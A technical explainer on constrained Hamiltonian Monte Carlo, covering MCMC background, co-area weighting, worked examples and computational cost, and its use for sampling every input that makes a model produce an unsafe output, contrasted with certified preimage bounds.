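# Sampling every input that produces a given output: constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the mapping of unsafe model behaviour

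## Inputs, outputs and the sampling methods this subject rests on

A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output, such as a label or a score. The preimage of an output, or of a set of outputs, is the set of all inputs that the model maps to it. In AI safety, the outputs of interest are mostly bad ones, such as a wrong label or a steering command that ends in a collision, so the preimage is the set of all inputs that cause the failure. Researchers can often find individual inputs in this set, but describing the whole set is much harder. One method that attempts this, constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (constrained HMC), moves along the surface of inputs that share one exact output. It extends Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an older sampling method that is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.

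### The preimage of a two-input classifier

For a function f, a domain X of allowed inputs and a set Y of outputs, the preimage of Y is {x in X : f(x) in Y}. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition to study safety properties of neural networks. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2020) uses nearly the same definition to study what a single artificial neuron responds to. It also requires x to be a valid input, which for images means that the pixel values are in the proper range and the image looks natural.

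Their simplest case is a logistic model, which adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Take one with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = σ(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Suppose a score of 0.5 or more counts as unsafe. The score reaches 0.5 where x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, so the unsafe inputs fill the triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), which covers one eighth of the unit square. No such formula is available for a deep network, and computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

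An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong, usually one that an attacker has made by slightly changing an ordinary input. In the two-input model, the point (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.40 and passes as safe, while (0.76, 0.76) scores 0.52 and is unsafe. The second point proves that the preimage is not empty and comes close to an ordinary input. Because f is continuous and the score lies strictly above the threshold, a small patch around that point is unsafe too. The example does not show how far the patch extends, whether there are unsafe patches elsewhere that look quite different, or how often an input drawn in normal use would fall in any of them.

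Researchers have disagreed about how large the regions of inputs that cause failures are. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) contrasts an early view that failures lie in low-probability regions scattered densely through the input space with a later view that they span a contiguous space of many dimensions. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) cites work by Gu and Rigazio, who found that pockets of adversarial examples are relatively large in volume and locally continuous.

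How close an adversarial example lies to an input is a poor guide to how common failures are. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews results for "concentrated" input distributions, in which most points lie near the boundary of any sizeable set. As the number of input coordinates grows, most correctly classified points come within an ever smaller mean square change of the error region. For example, suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates, each an independent standard normal number, and the model fails whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3.09. Only one input in a thousand fails by chance, yet an attack could make almost any input fail with a small shift. A typical input has length 100 and needs a shift of only about 3, some 3 per cent of its length.

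Attacks also miss failures. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, work with neural networks that mark out the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. The usual training method searches for counterexamples by following gradients. This search covers only a narrow neighbourhood of its current point, so it can find no violations even when unsafe states remain elsewhere. When they replaced it with an approximate enumeration of the whole failure set, certification took less time on every benchmark and the certified regions were generally larger. The benchmarks were control problems, including a small racing car, so the result does not carry over directly to image or language models. It is still fairly direct evidence that the shape of a failure set holds useful information that scattered points do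 not.

### A surface and a region

The term "preimage" is used for two kinds of set, which call for different algorithms. The inputs with f(x) = c form a constraint surface, which has zero volume in the input space. When f is a harm score, the inputs with f(x) ≥ c form an unsafe region, which usually has positive volume if the inputs are continuous. In the two-input model, the inputs with f(x) = 0.5 form a line segment about 0.71 long. It has no area, so a point drawn at random from the square will never land on it. The inputs with f(x) ≥ 0.5 form a triangle, which random draws hit one time in eight.

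The surface is the right target when the output must match something exactly. Graham and Storkey (2017), in *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models*, consider a program that turns random numbers into images, and look for the random numbers whose images match the known part of a picture, to fill in the missing part. *A Replica Exchange Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method for Disconnected Implicit Manifolds* (Wang and Han, 2026) gives an example from molecular simulation, where the constraint may be a set of fixed bond lengths. An auditor would sample a surface to study the border where a model's verdict changes, or to collect images to which a classifier assigns identical scores in every class. For most safety questions, though, the right target is the region. If 0.9 is the threshold for harm, an input that scores 0.93 belongs on the map as much as one that scores exactly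 0.9.

A sampler that generates outputs and checks them against the target can treat the surface as a very thin region, accepting any input whose output comes within a tolerance ε of the target. Graham and Storkey explain that the chance of acceptance then falls to zero as ε does. With m outputs to match, the accepted volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power m, so with ten outputs each halving of the tolerance makes a hit about a thousand times rarer.

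Let F take n inputs and return m outputs. Its Jacobian at a point is the m-by-n matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, with one row per output. If the m rows are linearly independent at a solution of F(x) = y (the matrix has "full row rank"), the solutions near that point form a smooth constraint surface of dimension n − m. When this holds at every solution, y is called a regular value of F. The dimension is n − m because a small move d changes the outputs by approximately the Jacobian times d. Each independent row rules out one direction of movement, which leaves n − m directions that keep the outputs approximately fixed.

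A test function from Au, Graham and Thiery (2020), in *Manifold lifting*, shows what can go wrong. It has two inputs and one output:

F(a, b) = b² + a²(a² − ½).

The Jacobian is the single row (4a³ − a, 2b). It vanishes only at the origin, where F = 0, and at a = ±½, b = 0, where F = −1/16. The value 1 is therefore regular, and the inputs that produce it form one smooth loop. The inputs that produce 0 form a figure of eight, which is not smooth at the origin, where it crosses itself. Only two isolated points produce −1/16. Every value between −1/16 and 0 is regular, but the inputs that produce it form two separate ovals, so regularity guarantees that the solution set is smooth near each point but not that it is in one piece.

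A classifier that reads images of 784 pixels and returns ten raw class scores has constraint surfaces of dimension 774 wherever its Jacobian has full row rank. If it returns ten probabilities instead, they always add up to one, so one row of the Jacobian is a linear combination of the other nine and the Jacobian never has full row rank. Dropping one of the probabilities can restore full row rank, and the surface then has dimension 775.

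### The base density

Defining a random sample from a set requires a base density as well as the set itself. A base density is a probability distribution over all inputs that determines how much weight each one carries. In Graham and Storkey's setting, this is the known density ρ from which programs draw their random inputs. For an unsafe region, the target distribution is ρ(x) inside the region and zero outside, rescaled so that the total is one. For a constraint surface, the target needs a further factor to correct for the surface's local thickness.

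The choice of input distribution greatly affects the probability of failure. If the two inputs of the toy classifier are uniform on the unit square, the unsafe triangle has probability 0.125. If large values are rarer, with density 4(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), the same triangle has probability 0.010, so failures are one-twelfth as frequent even though the model hasn't changed. Samples from the triangle also shift away from the corner at (1, 1) and towards the sloping edge.

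That shift can be extreme when failures are rare. Suppose a single input follows the standard normal distribution and the model fails when the input exceeds 5. The average failing input is then about 5.19, so nearly all the probability in the failure region lies close to the boundary, and a sample from the surface f(x) = c could stand in for a sample from the region f(x) ≥ c. This may not hold for other densities and functions.

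### Markov chain Monte Carlo

The simplest way to sample an unsafe region is to draw inputs from the base density and discard the safe ones. Getting one unsafe input takes an average of eight draws under the uniform density above, 96 under the tilted one, and a million if the model fails once in a million inputs. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this waste by starting from a point already in the region, which can be any adversarial example, and taking random steps from there.

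MCMC is a random walk whose long-run visiting frequencies match the target distribution, here written π. The standard recipe comes from Metropolis and co-workers in 1953, with a generalisation by Hastings in 1970. At the current point x, the algorithm draws a candidate x* from some proposal distribution q, for example a small random step. As Mukherjee and Vats (2026) set out in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, it accepts the candidate with probability

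min{1, [π(x*) q(x | x*)] / [π(x) q(x* | x)]}.

If the algorithm rejects the candidate, the chain stays where it is and counts the current point again. When a step from x to x* is as likely to be proposed as the step back, the q terms cancel, leaving only the ratio of the two target densities. The rescaling constant in π also cancels, which matters because this constant is the probability of the unsafe region, which nobody knows in advance.

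Suppose the chain is sampling the tilted density and is at (0.8, 0.8), where the density is proportional to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A candidate at (0.9, 0.75) lies in the triangle and has density proportional to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the chain accepts it with probability 0.025/0.04 = 0.625. The chain always accepts the reverse move because it leads to a higher density. Moves between the two points therefore balance, since 0.04 × 0.625 = 0.025 × 1. The same balance holds for every pair of points, so the visiting frequencies stay at π once they have reached it. A candidate at (0.7, 0.75) falls outside the triangle, where π is zero, so the chain always rejects it.

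The rule does not guarantee speed. Successive points resemble each other, and a chain is useful only if it mixes, meaning that its position stops depending on where it started and it visits all parts of the target in a reasonable time. Random steps mix slowly in long, narrow regions. *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) gives an example with two strongly correlated variables, where the target is about ten times as wide in one direction as in the other (standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.14). The narrow direction limits the length of a step. Ten such steps in a straight line would cover the wide direction, but a random walk often reverses direction and needs about a hundred.

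### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes the walk keep going in one direction for a while. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth devised it in 1987 for simulations in particle physics, and Neal brought it into statistics with his work on neural networks. The method treats the current input as the position of a ball on a frictionless surface whose height is

U(x) = −log π(x),

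so that probable inputs lie in the valleys. It gives the ball a random push and follows its motion for some time, and wherever the ball ends up is the next candidate. The push is a momentum p with one component for each input, drawn from a normal distribution. With unit mass the ball has kinetic energy K(p) = |p|²/2, and the total energy H(x, p) = U(x) + K(p) is the Hamiltonian that gives the method its name. True frictionless motion keeps H constant.

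A computer has to simulate the motion in small steps of size ε. The usual scheme is the leapfrog step, which has three parts:

1. Half a step for the momentum: p ← p − (ε/2) ∇U(x)
2. A full step for the position: x ← x + ε p
3. Another half step for the momentum, with the slope at the new position: p ← p − (ε/2) ∇U(x)

After L leapfrog steps, the algorithm applies the Metropolis rule to the total energy H, accepting the end point with probability min{1, exp(H at the start − H at the end)}. It then discards the momentum, draws a new one and begins again.

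One step worked by hand shows how accurate the scheme is. For a standard normal target, U(x) = x²/2 and the slope at x is x. Suppose the step starts at x = 0 with p = 1 and ε = 0.3. The slope at 0 is zero, so the first half step leaves p at 1, and the position then moves to 0.3. The second half step lowers p to 1 − 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.955. The energy has risen from 0.5 to 0.501, so a candidate at this point would have a 99.9 per cent chance of acceptance. Euler's method, a cruder scheme, updates both quantities from their old values. In this example it multiplies the energy by 1.09 at every step, so after twenty steps the energy is more than five times too large. In Neal's plot of the two paths, Euler's spirals outwards without limit, while the leapfrog path is indistinguishable from the true circle.

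Leapfrog has this stability because it preserves volume. A small cloud of starting points may stretch or bend as it moves, but its volume stays the same. Leapfrog is also reversible, so flipping the momentum at the end and running the same number of steps leads back to the start. The simple acceptance rule depends on both properties. Without volume preservation, it would need a correction factor that is often infeasible to compute. Without reversibility, moves from one point to another would no longer be balanced by moves back. Any version of HMC that adds constraints has to keep both properties.

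The user must choose the step size ε, and the narrowest direction of the target distribution limits how large it can be. For a normal distribution, the simulation becomes unstable once ε exceeds twice the smallest standard deviation. Mukherjee and Vats ran a standard normal target for a fixed simulated time of 10. The chain accepted 99.95 per cent of candidates with steps of 0.1, about 92 per cent with steps of 1, and only 0.4 per cent with a single step of 10. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that a chain works well, because a chain that barely moves at each iteration will accept nearly every candidate. In high dimensions, the theoretically recommended rate is about 65 per cent.

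Neal compared HMC with the random walk, using the same amount of computation for each, on a target with 100 independent variables whose standard deviations ran from 0.01 to 1. For most of the variables, the error in HMC's estimates of the mean was roughly a tenth of the random walk's. For d independent variables of the same kind, Neal finds that computing time grows as d² for the random walk and as d to the power 1.25 for HMC. Ignoring constant factors, this makes HMC about a thousand times faster at 10,000 inputs. But HMC requires continuous inputs and a differentiable target density.

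At the edge of an unsafe region, π drops abruptly to zero, and the slope of U does not indicate that the edge is near. *Nested Sampling with Constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2010) handles this by reflection. Whenever a position step lands outside the region, the algorithm replaces the next momentum step with p ← p − 2(p·n)n, where n is the unit vector along the gradient of the constraint function. In the toy triangle, a ball that crosses the sloping edge while moving straight left comes back moving straight up. The algorithm rejects any trajectory that ends outside the region. This is still ordinary HMC on a set of positive volume, although others use the name "constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo" for motion held on a surface.

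Bouncing the simulated particle off boundaries doesn't help on a constraint surface, because the surface has no interior for the particle to move in. Wang and Han point out that ordinary Hamiltonian motion almost surely leaves such a surface, however short the simulation. Constrained HMC therefore projects the particle back onto the surface at every step.

### Three ways to describe the set

Sampling is one of three ways to describe a preimage. It produces a list of inputs that people can look at, and if the chain mixes, the proportions in the list reflect the base density. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán instead build their list by optimisation, pushing the images apart while keeping a neuron's activation for each image within a chosen range. They obtained 500 varied pictures that excite a "volcano" neuron, some with lava on land and some with lava in water. The pictures show what the neuron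 responds to, but their proportions don't show how common each kind is.

Another answer is to bound the set with simple shapes. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input, then uses these bounds to derive one shape inside the preimage and another that contains it. If the shapes are boxes in the toy example, the square from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 1) contains only unsafe inputs and covers half of the triangle, while the square from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) contains the whole triangle and has twice its area. Every input outside the larger square is therefore safe, which no finite list of samples can guarantee.

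The remaining answer is a single number, the probability that an input drawn from the base density falls in the set. Marzari and colleagues give a simple estimate for a uniform density: draw k inputs, count the fraction that the network maps to the target output, and multiply by the volume of the domain. A few hundred draws would be enough for the toy triangle. But if a failure happens once in a billion inputs, a million draws would almost certainly contain no failures, and the estimate would be zero.

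## The case for walking along the constraint surface

Constrained HMC starts from one input that gives the chosen output and records only inputs that give the same output, typically to about nine decimal places. An adversarial attack can also find such inputs, but a single constrained HMC trajectory can move the chain far across the surface they form, and in the long run the chain visits regions of that surface with frequencies that match a density the user can write down in advance.

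### Why a soft penalty forces small steps

The obvious alternative is to keep ordinary HMC and add a penalty for missing the target. For one output f with target value c, the height of the landscape becomes

U(x) = −log ρ(x) + (f(x) − c)²/(2τ²),

where ρ is the base density and τ is the tolerance. The penalty turns the constraint surface into the floor of a narrow valley. Near the surface, f changes by |∇f| per unit of distance, where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of derivatives of f. The valley's cross-section is therefore close to a normal distribution with standard deviation τ/|∇f|. The largest stable leapfrog step is about twice this figure at the narrowest point, so halving the tolerance halves the step, while the valley stays as long as before.

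The ellipse x² + 4y² = 4 shows how severe this is. It contains every input (x, y) for which a model with output f(x, y) = x² + 4y² produces 4. On the ellipse, the gradient (2x, 8y) is longest at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where its length is 8. With a tolerance of 0.01, the valley's standard deviation there is 0.01/8 = 0.00125, so leapfrog steps must stay below twice that, or 0.0025. A particle moving at unit speed then needs nearly 2,000 steps to travel halfway round the ellipse, a distance of about 4.8. With a tolerance of 0.001, it needs nearly 20,000. A particle held on the ellipse can take steps of 0.1 and needs about 50.

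Au and colleagues measured the effect on their own two-input test function. Both the random walk and ordinary HMC needed step sizes proportional to the tolerance τ to keep their acceptance rates from falling towards zero. The number of steps needed to cross a fixed distance therefore grows as 1/τ² for the random walk and 1/τ for HMC, so tightening the tolerance a hundredfold makes the random walk 10,000 times slower and HMC 100 times slower. They also tried Riemannian HMC, which rescales its steps to suit the local shape of the target. Its particle would follow the bends of the valley if its motion were computed exactly, but the simulation is only approximate, so this method also needed smaller steps as the tolerance tightened. Constrained HMC kept a constant acceptance rate with a fixed step size.

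This argument applies to exact outputs. An unsafe region has an interior in which ordinary HMC can move without a shrinking tolerance, so an auditor who only wants examples from the region gains much less from constrained motion.

### From bond lengths to model outputs

Chemists met the same difficulty when they simulated molecules. Chemical bonds vibrate quickly, which limits the simulation's time step. The SHAKE algorithm, which Ryckaert, Ciccotti and Berendsen published in 1977, instead keeps the bond lengths constant by shifting the atoms after each step to restore the prescribed lengths. Andersen's RATTLE algorithm of 1983 also corrects the velocities, so that bonded atoms are not moving toward or away from each other. Molecular simulations of this kind may have a thousand or more degrees of freedom, according to *Monte Carlo on manifolds in high dimensions* (2023).

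SHAKE and RATTLE extend leapfrog while keeping the reversibility and volume preservation that HMC depends on. In 2005, Hartmann and Schütte used constrained motion within HMC to calculate the free energies of molecules. Brubaker, Salzmann and Urtasun brought the idea into machine learning in *A Family of MCMC Methods on Implicitly Defined Manifolds* (2012). They gave a general algorithm for surfaces defined by equations and used it to sample unit vectors, matrices with perpendicular rows, and human poses with fixed limb lengths.

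Graham and Storkey's contribution was to point out that fixing the output of a program puts a constraint on its inputs. They don't claim the constrained sampler itself is new. Brubaker and colleagues had worked with surfaces chosen in advance, such as the sphere, whereas Graham and Storkey's surface is the set of inputs that reproduces the observed data, which may have no simple description. Their aim was Bayesian inference, working out which hidden causes could have produced some data and how probable each one is. They don't discuss safety, but their method needs only a differentiable function and a known base density, so a harm score can replace their simulator and the pixels of an image can replace its random inputs.

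### The density on the surface

Points on a constraint surface should not all have the same weight, even when the base density ρ is uniform. Suppose a sampler keeps every input whose output lies between c and c + δ, where δ is small. These inputs fill a thin shell whose thickness at x is about δ/|∇f(x)|, because the steeper f is, the shorter the distance over which its output changes by δ. For the ellipse, the shell of inputs with outputs between 4 and 4.04 is about 0.01 thick at (2, 0) and 0.005 thick at (0, 1). As δ shrinks, the shell remains about twice as thick at (2, 0) as at (0, 1). The correct density on the surface is therefore proportional to ρ(x)/|∇f(x)|.

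The co-area formula extends this to several outputs. Let F be the function, J its Jacobian and dS an element of surface area. For any suitable function h,

∫ h(x) √det(JJᵀ) dx = ∫ [ ∫ over F(x) = v of h(x) dS ] dv.

The left side integrates over the whole input space. The right side integrates over one constraint surface at a time and then over all output values v. To find the density, take any quantity g(x) whose average is of interest and set h = gρ/√det(JJᵀ). The left side becomes ∫ g(x) ρ(x) dx, the average of g under the base density. Probability theory gives another expression for that average, namely the integral over v of E[g | F = v] p(v), where E[g | F = v] is the average of g among inputs with output v, and p(v) is the probability density of that output. Because the two expressions agree for every choice of g, they must agree at each output value separately:

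E[g | F = v] = (1/p(v)) ∫ over F(x) = v of g(x) ρ(x)/√det(JJᵀ) dS.

The target density for the chain is therefore

π(x) ∝ ρ(x) / √det(JJᵀ),

and the factor 1/√det(JJᵀ) is the co-area weight. With a single output, det(JJᵀ) is |∇f|², so the weight reduces to 1/|∇f|, as in the shell argument. Graham and Storkey present their derivation as largely a restatement of results in *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012), by Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani. It requires the Jacobian to have full row rank at almost every input.

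A standard Gaussian base density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which equals 0.135 at the point (2, 0) on the ellipse and 0.607 at (0, 1). Multiplying these values by the co-area weights, 1/4 and 1/8, gives 0.034 and 0.076, so the target densities are in a ratio of about 0.45 to 1. A sampler that left out the weights would use a ratio of 0.22 to 1, and would visit the area around (2, 0) half as often as it should relative to the area around (0, 1).

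The weight depends on the function as well as on the surface. The equation (1 + x²)(x² + 4y² − 4) = 0 describes the same ellipse, but its gradient is five times as long at (2, 0) and unchanged at (0, 1), so the ratio drops from 0.45 to 0.09. Murph, Hannig and Williams (2022), in *Generalized Fiducial Inference on Differentiable Manifolds*, criticise an earlier method of concentrating a density on a surface because it depends on the constraint function in this way. The objection matters less when the function is a model's actual output, since the question is then about inputs that give that output. It also doesn't matter whether an auditor measures a single harm score as a probability or as log-odds, because switching between them multiplies the gradient by the same number everywhere on the surface, and constant factors cancel in the chain's acceptance rule.

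An unsafe region consists of constraint surfaces, one for each score v at or above the threshold, and the p(v) in the formula determines how much probability each surface contributes. A chain on one surface does not calculate p(v), so its samples alone cannot give the probability of failure.

An auditor who knows the target density still needs a way to sample from it. One option could be to run an attack from many random starting points and then reweight the results. Optimisation Monte Carlo, which Meeds and Welling published in 2015, works similarly. It draws some of a simulator's inputs at random, runs an optimiser to find values of the others that reproduce the data, and uses the Jacobian to weight each solution. Graham and Storkey warn that such reweighting can scale poorly as the number of dimensions grows. Their chain needs no reweighting because its long-run frequencies already follow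 the target density.

### One step on the ellipse

Constrained HMC takes a leapfrog step and corrects it at several points. The landscape now includes the co-area weight:

U(x) = −log ρ(x) + ½ log det(JJᵀ).

For the ellipse this is (x² + y²)/2 + ½ log(4x² + 64y²). Suppose the chain is at (2, 0) with momentum (0, 1) and a step size of 0.1. In Au and colleagues' version, the step goes as follows.

1. **Half-step in momentum.** The slope of U at (2, 0) is (2.5, 0), so the momentum becomes (0, 1) − 0.05 × (2.5, 0) = (−0.125, 1).
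2. **Projection to the tangent space.** The tangent space contains the directions in which a very small move leaves the output unchanged. At (2, 0) that means straight up or down. The algorithm replaces p with p − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jp, which removes the sideways part and leaves (0, 1).
3. **Move.** The position changes by 0.1 × (0, 1), to (2, 0.1). The output there is 4.04, so the particle has left the ellipse.
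4. **Projection to the surface.** The algorithm slides the point along the gradient direction at the old position, which is horizontal, until the output is 4 again. It finds the place by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the function with a straight-line approximation and solves that. The first iteration gives x = 1.99 and an error of 0.0001. The second gives x = 1.98997 and an error below one part in a billion. The new position is about (1.990, 0.1).
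5. **Second half-step in momentum.** The particle actually travelled (−0.010, 0.1), so its average momentum over the step was (−0.100, 1). Half a step with the slope at the new position, followed by another tangent projection, gives (−0.197, 0.981), which points along the ellipse at the new position.
6. **Reversibility check.** The algorithm runs the step backwards from the new position and confirms that it returns to (2, 0).

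After the chosen number of steps, the Metropolis rule compares the total energy at the start and end of the trajectory. In this example, one step raises the energy by 0.00035, so the chain would accept the move with probability 99.96 per cent. It then draws a new random momentum, projects it to the tangent space and starts the next trajectory.

The correction in the fourth step runs along the old gradient and usually does not lead to the nearest point on the surface. It represents the force that would hold a real particle on the surface during the step. Correcting along the old gradient also makes the step preserve volume, as leapfrog does.

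The reversibility check is necessary because the equation in the fourth step can have several solutions or none. The horizontal line through (2, 0.1) also meets the ellipse at (−1.990, 0.1). If the solver returned that point, the backward step would end near (−1.44, 0.69) instead of at (2, 0), and the algorithm would reject the move. With a step size of 1.2, the particle would reach (2, 1.2), and the horizontal line through that point misses the ellipse, so the algorithm would reject this move too. Without the check, the chain could make moves it could not reverse, and it would no longer visit points with the target frequencies. Every sample would still produce the right output, so the samples would not reveal the mistake.

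The check came from *Monte Carlo on manifolds* (Zappa, Holmes-Cerfon and Goodman, 2017), which presents a random walk on surfaces that needs only first derivatives of the constraints. *Multiple projection Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms on submanifolds* (2020) credits Zappa and colleagues with first noticing that the check was important. Graham and Storkey's printed algorithm has no explicit check. *Manifold Markov chain Monte Carlo methods for Bayesian inference* (Graham, Thiery and Beskos, 2019) includes one and accepts a step only if the return lands within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the start. Au and colleagues allowed Newton's method up to 50 iterations. It took 5 to 10 on average but failed to converge for "a non-negligible fraction of the proposals".

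The chain also needs a starting point exactly on the surface. Graham and Storkey suggest solving for as many inputs as there are outputs and holding the rest fixed. For a single continuous harm score, one input that scores below the chosen value and one that scores above it are enough. The score equals the chosen value somewhere on the line between them, and repeatedly halving the interval finds such a point to any precision.

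### What the limiting distribution guarantees

Brubaker and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the distribution of a constrained HMC chain converges to the target from any starting point on the surface. The surface must be smooth and in one piece, which is not guaranteed for the surfaces of a neural network, and the Jacobian must have full row rank everywhere on it. The target density must be smooth and positive, and the step size must be small enough. In the projection, exactly one momentum and one correction must join any two nearby points, and the solver must return that correction. The reversibility check was introduced later to deal with steps where the solver fails to do this.

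The theorem covers only the limit of an infinitely long run and gives no rate of convergence. To measure speed in practice, Brubaker and colleagues sampled a distribution on the unit sphere in six dimensions and counted effectively independent samples per second, a measure that discounts successive samples that resemble one another. A constrained random walk produced 90 per second, and a specialised method from earlier work produced 161. Constrained HMC produced 184 with four steps per trajectory, 441 with two, and 619 with one. Following the slope of the density helped, but long trajectories did not. Brubaker and colleagues suggest that reaching distant points is less useful on a small closed surface, where a long trajectory begins to double back. If so, the advantage of long moves depends on the surface being large compared with a single step.

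### Graham and Storkey's experiments

Graham and Storkey tested their method on three problems, and the results ranged from a clear success to no improvement. The first problem was a simulation of predator and prey populations with random disturbances. Four unknown parameters controlled how the populations grew and shrank. The simulation recorded both populations at each of 50 time steps, giving 100 outputs to match. It had 104 inputs, made up of the four parameters and two random disturbances per time step, so the constraint surface had four dimensions.

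Methods that guess and check did very badly here. Rejection sampling accepted none of a million samples, even with a tolerance of 1,000 on the distance between the simulated populations and the data (both populations started at 100). A simple MCMC method made no moves in several runs of 100,000 updates at a tolerance of 100. A more adaptive MCMC method worked at tolerances of 100 and 10, but at 100 its parameter estimates were much more spread out, and even at 10 they showed false peaks for two of the four parameters. Constrained HMC matched all 100 numbers exactly. Each of its updates took far more computation, but it still produced more effectively independent samples per unit of computing time than the adaptive method did at a tolerance of 100.

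The second problem was to recover a three-dimensional human pose from the positions of 19 joints in flat images. The unknowns included the joint angles, the lengths of the bones and the position of the camera. With two camera views, constrained HMC tended to give more accurate estimates than ordinary HMC for the same computing time, particularly in longer runs. Ordinary HMC often got stuck with a few joints in the wrong place, because it couldn't correct them without moving others out of line. With one camera view, depth is ambiguous, and constrained HMC moved between different plausible poses that fitted the image. This problem is the closest of the three to a safety audit, since the aim is to find the different inputs that lead to one output. But the numerical comparison used only three test scenes, and the evidence that ordinary HMC got stuck came from looking at individual runs.

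The third problem was to complete an image of a handwritten digit when only a quarter of it was known, using a generative network to supply candidates for the rest. Constrained HMC took about 40 times as long per sample as ordinary HMC, but its successive samples differed more from one another. When Graham and Storkey kept only every fortieth sample from the ordinary chain to allow for the difference in time, the two methods were about equally efficient.

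A likely reason for the difference is how tightly the outputs restrict the inputs. The predator–prey model had to match its data exactly, whereas the digit network assumes some random noise in every pixel, which gives ordinary HMC a wider region to move in. Later experiments by Au and colleagues support this explanation. They gave each output a noise variable and required the output plus its noise to equal the data exactly, so that constrained HMC could handle any noise level. As they reduced the noise from 10 to 0.001 on a problem with about 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 observations, ordinary HMC became steadily less efficient, while the efficiency of constrained HMC hardly changed.

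Another of their experiments gives a stronger reason to be wary of the soft alternative. The task was to fit a nerve cell model in which several parameters can change together without affecting the output. With low noise, one version of ordinary HMC passed the standard convergence test, which checks whether several independent chains disagree. Plots of the samples showed that it had covered only part of the set that constrained HMC covered, and had missed the narrowest parts. At one of the low noise levels, just over 2 per cent of its trajectories had failed in those narrow parts, too few for the automatic tuning to shorten the steps. An auditor who relied on such a sampler could miss a whole region of the preimage without any warning.

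### What a step costs

These benefits require extra computation, because the algorithm has to solve a set of nonlinear equations at every step. Three parts of the calculation take most of the computing time, and the time for each depends more on the number of outputs than on the number of inputs.

The first is the Jacobian. A backward pass calculates the derivatives of one output with respect to all the inputs, and takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the model. With m outputs, the algorithm needs m backward passes. Newton's method recalculates the Jacobian at every iteration. To reduce computation, Graham and Storkey keep the matrix JJᵀ from the start of the step, so each further iteration only has to run the model. In most of Au and colleagues' experiments, however, the full Newton method sampled better even after they counted its extra computation.

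The second is linear algebra. The projections and the co-area weight require factorising the m-by-m matrix JJᵀ, and the work grows as the cube of m. With a thousand outputs, each factorisation takes about 300 million arithmetic operations, and doubling the number of outputs multiplies this by eight. Special structure can reduce the work. When each output has its own noise input, as in the digit network, Graham and Storkey cut the growth from the cube of m to the square. For random processes observed at many times, Graham and colleagues cut the growth in work per step from cubic to linear in the number of observations by temporarily fixing some of the intermediate states.

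Third, the slope of the landscape U depends on second derivatives of the model, because U contains the term ½ log det(JJᵀ), which is built from first derivatives. Software can calculate the second derivatives automatically, but for many outputs they add considerably to the computation.

All three become cheap when there is only one output, such as a harm score. Consider a language model that represents each token, or item of its vocabulary, by a vector of 4,096 numbers called a token embedding. A prompt of 100 tokens has 409,600 coordinates. Suppose for the moment that a sampler may vary all of them continuously, although real text allows only the vectors in the vocabulary. The Jacobian is then a single row of 409,600 numbers, and one backward pass produces it. The matrix JJᵀ is the single number |∇f|², so there is nothing to factorise, and the projection to the tangent space becomes

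p ← p − ∇f (∇f·p)/|∇f|²,

which takes under two million arithmetic operations, a tiny amount compared with running the model.

The second derivatives are manageable too. The slope of log |∇f| is H∇f/|∇f|², where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so it requires only the product of H with one vector. Standard software calculates that product with about as much compute as a few backward passes, without forming the full matrix, which would have about 168 billion entries. At (2, 0) on the ellipse, H∇f is (8, 0) and |∇f|² is 16, which gives (0.5, 0). Adding (2, 0) from the Gaussian base density gives the slope of (2.5, 0) used in the worked step.

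If the projection that uses less computation needs 5 to 10 iterations, a step and its reversibility check run the model 10 to 20 times, plus a few backward passes. A trajectory of 20 steps therefore runs the model 200 to 400 times. Random sampling needs about a billion runs to find each one-in-a-billion failure. The computation for a constrained step does not depend on how rare the chosen score is, but the chain still needs a starting point with that score and enough steps to mix.

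## The case for certified bounds instead of samples

A part of the input space may contain unsafe inputs even if a constrained HMC chain runs for a month without entering it, because the chain may have had no route there or too little time. Any finite list of inputs has the same weakness. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs mathematically, therefore prefer to enclose the unsafe inputs in a simple shape. This outer approximation of the preimage contains every unsafe input, though it may also include some safe ones. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, give the example of a controller that must not steer into an obstacle. If the system stays outside an outer approximation of the states that lead to a collision, it cannot collide at the next step.

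An inner approximation contains only inputs that produce the target output, but it may miss some of them. Removing an inner approximation of the safe inputs from the domain leaves an outer approximation of the unsafe ones, so a result of one kind also gives a result of the other.

An ordinary verifier reports only whether an unsafe input exists. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that proving none exists settles the matter, but finding one leaves open how many there are and how likely the system is to meet them. Preimage bounds are meant to answer those questions.

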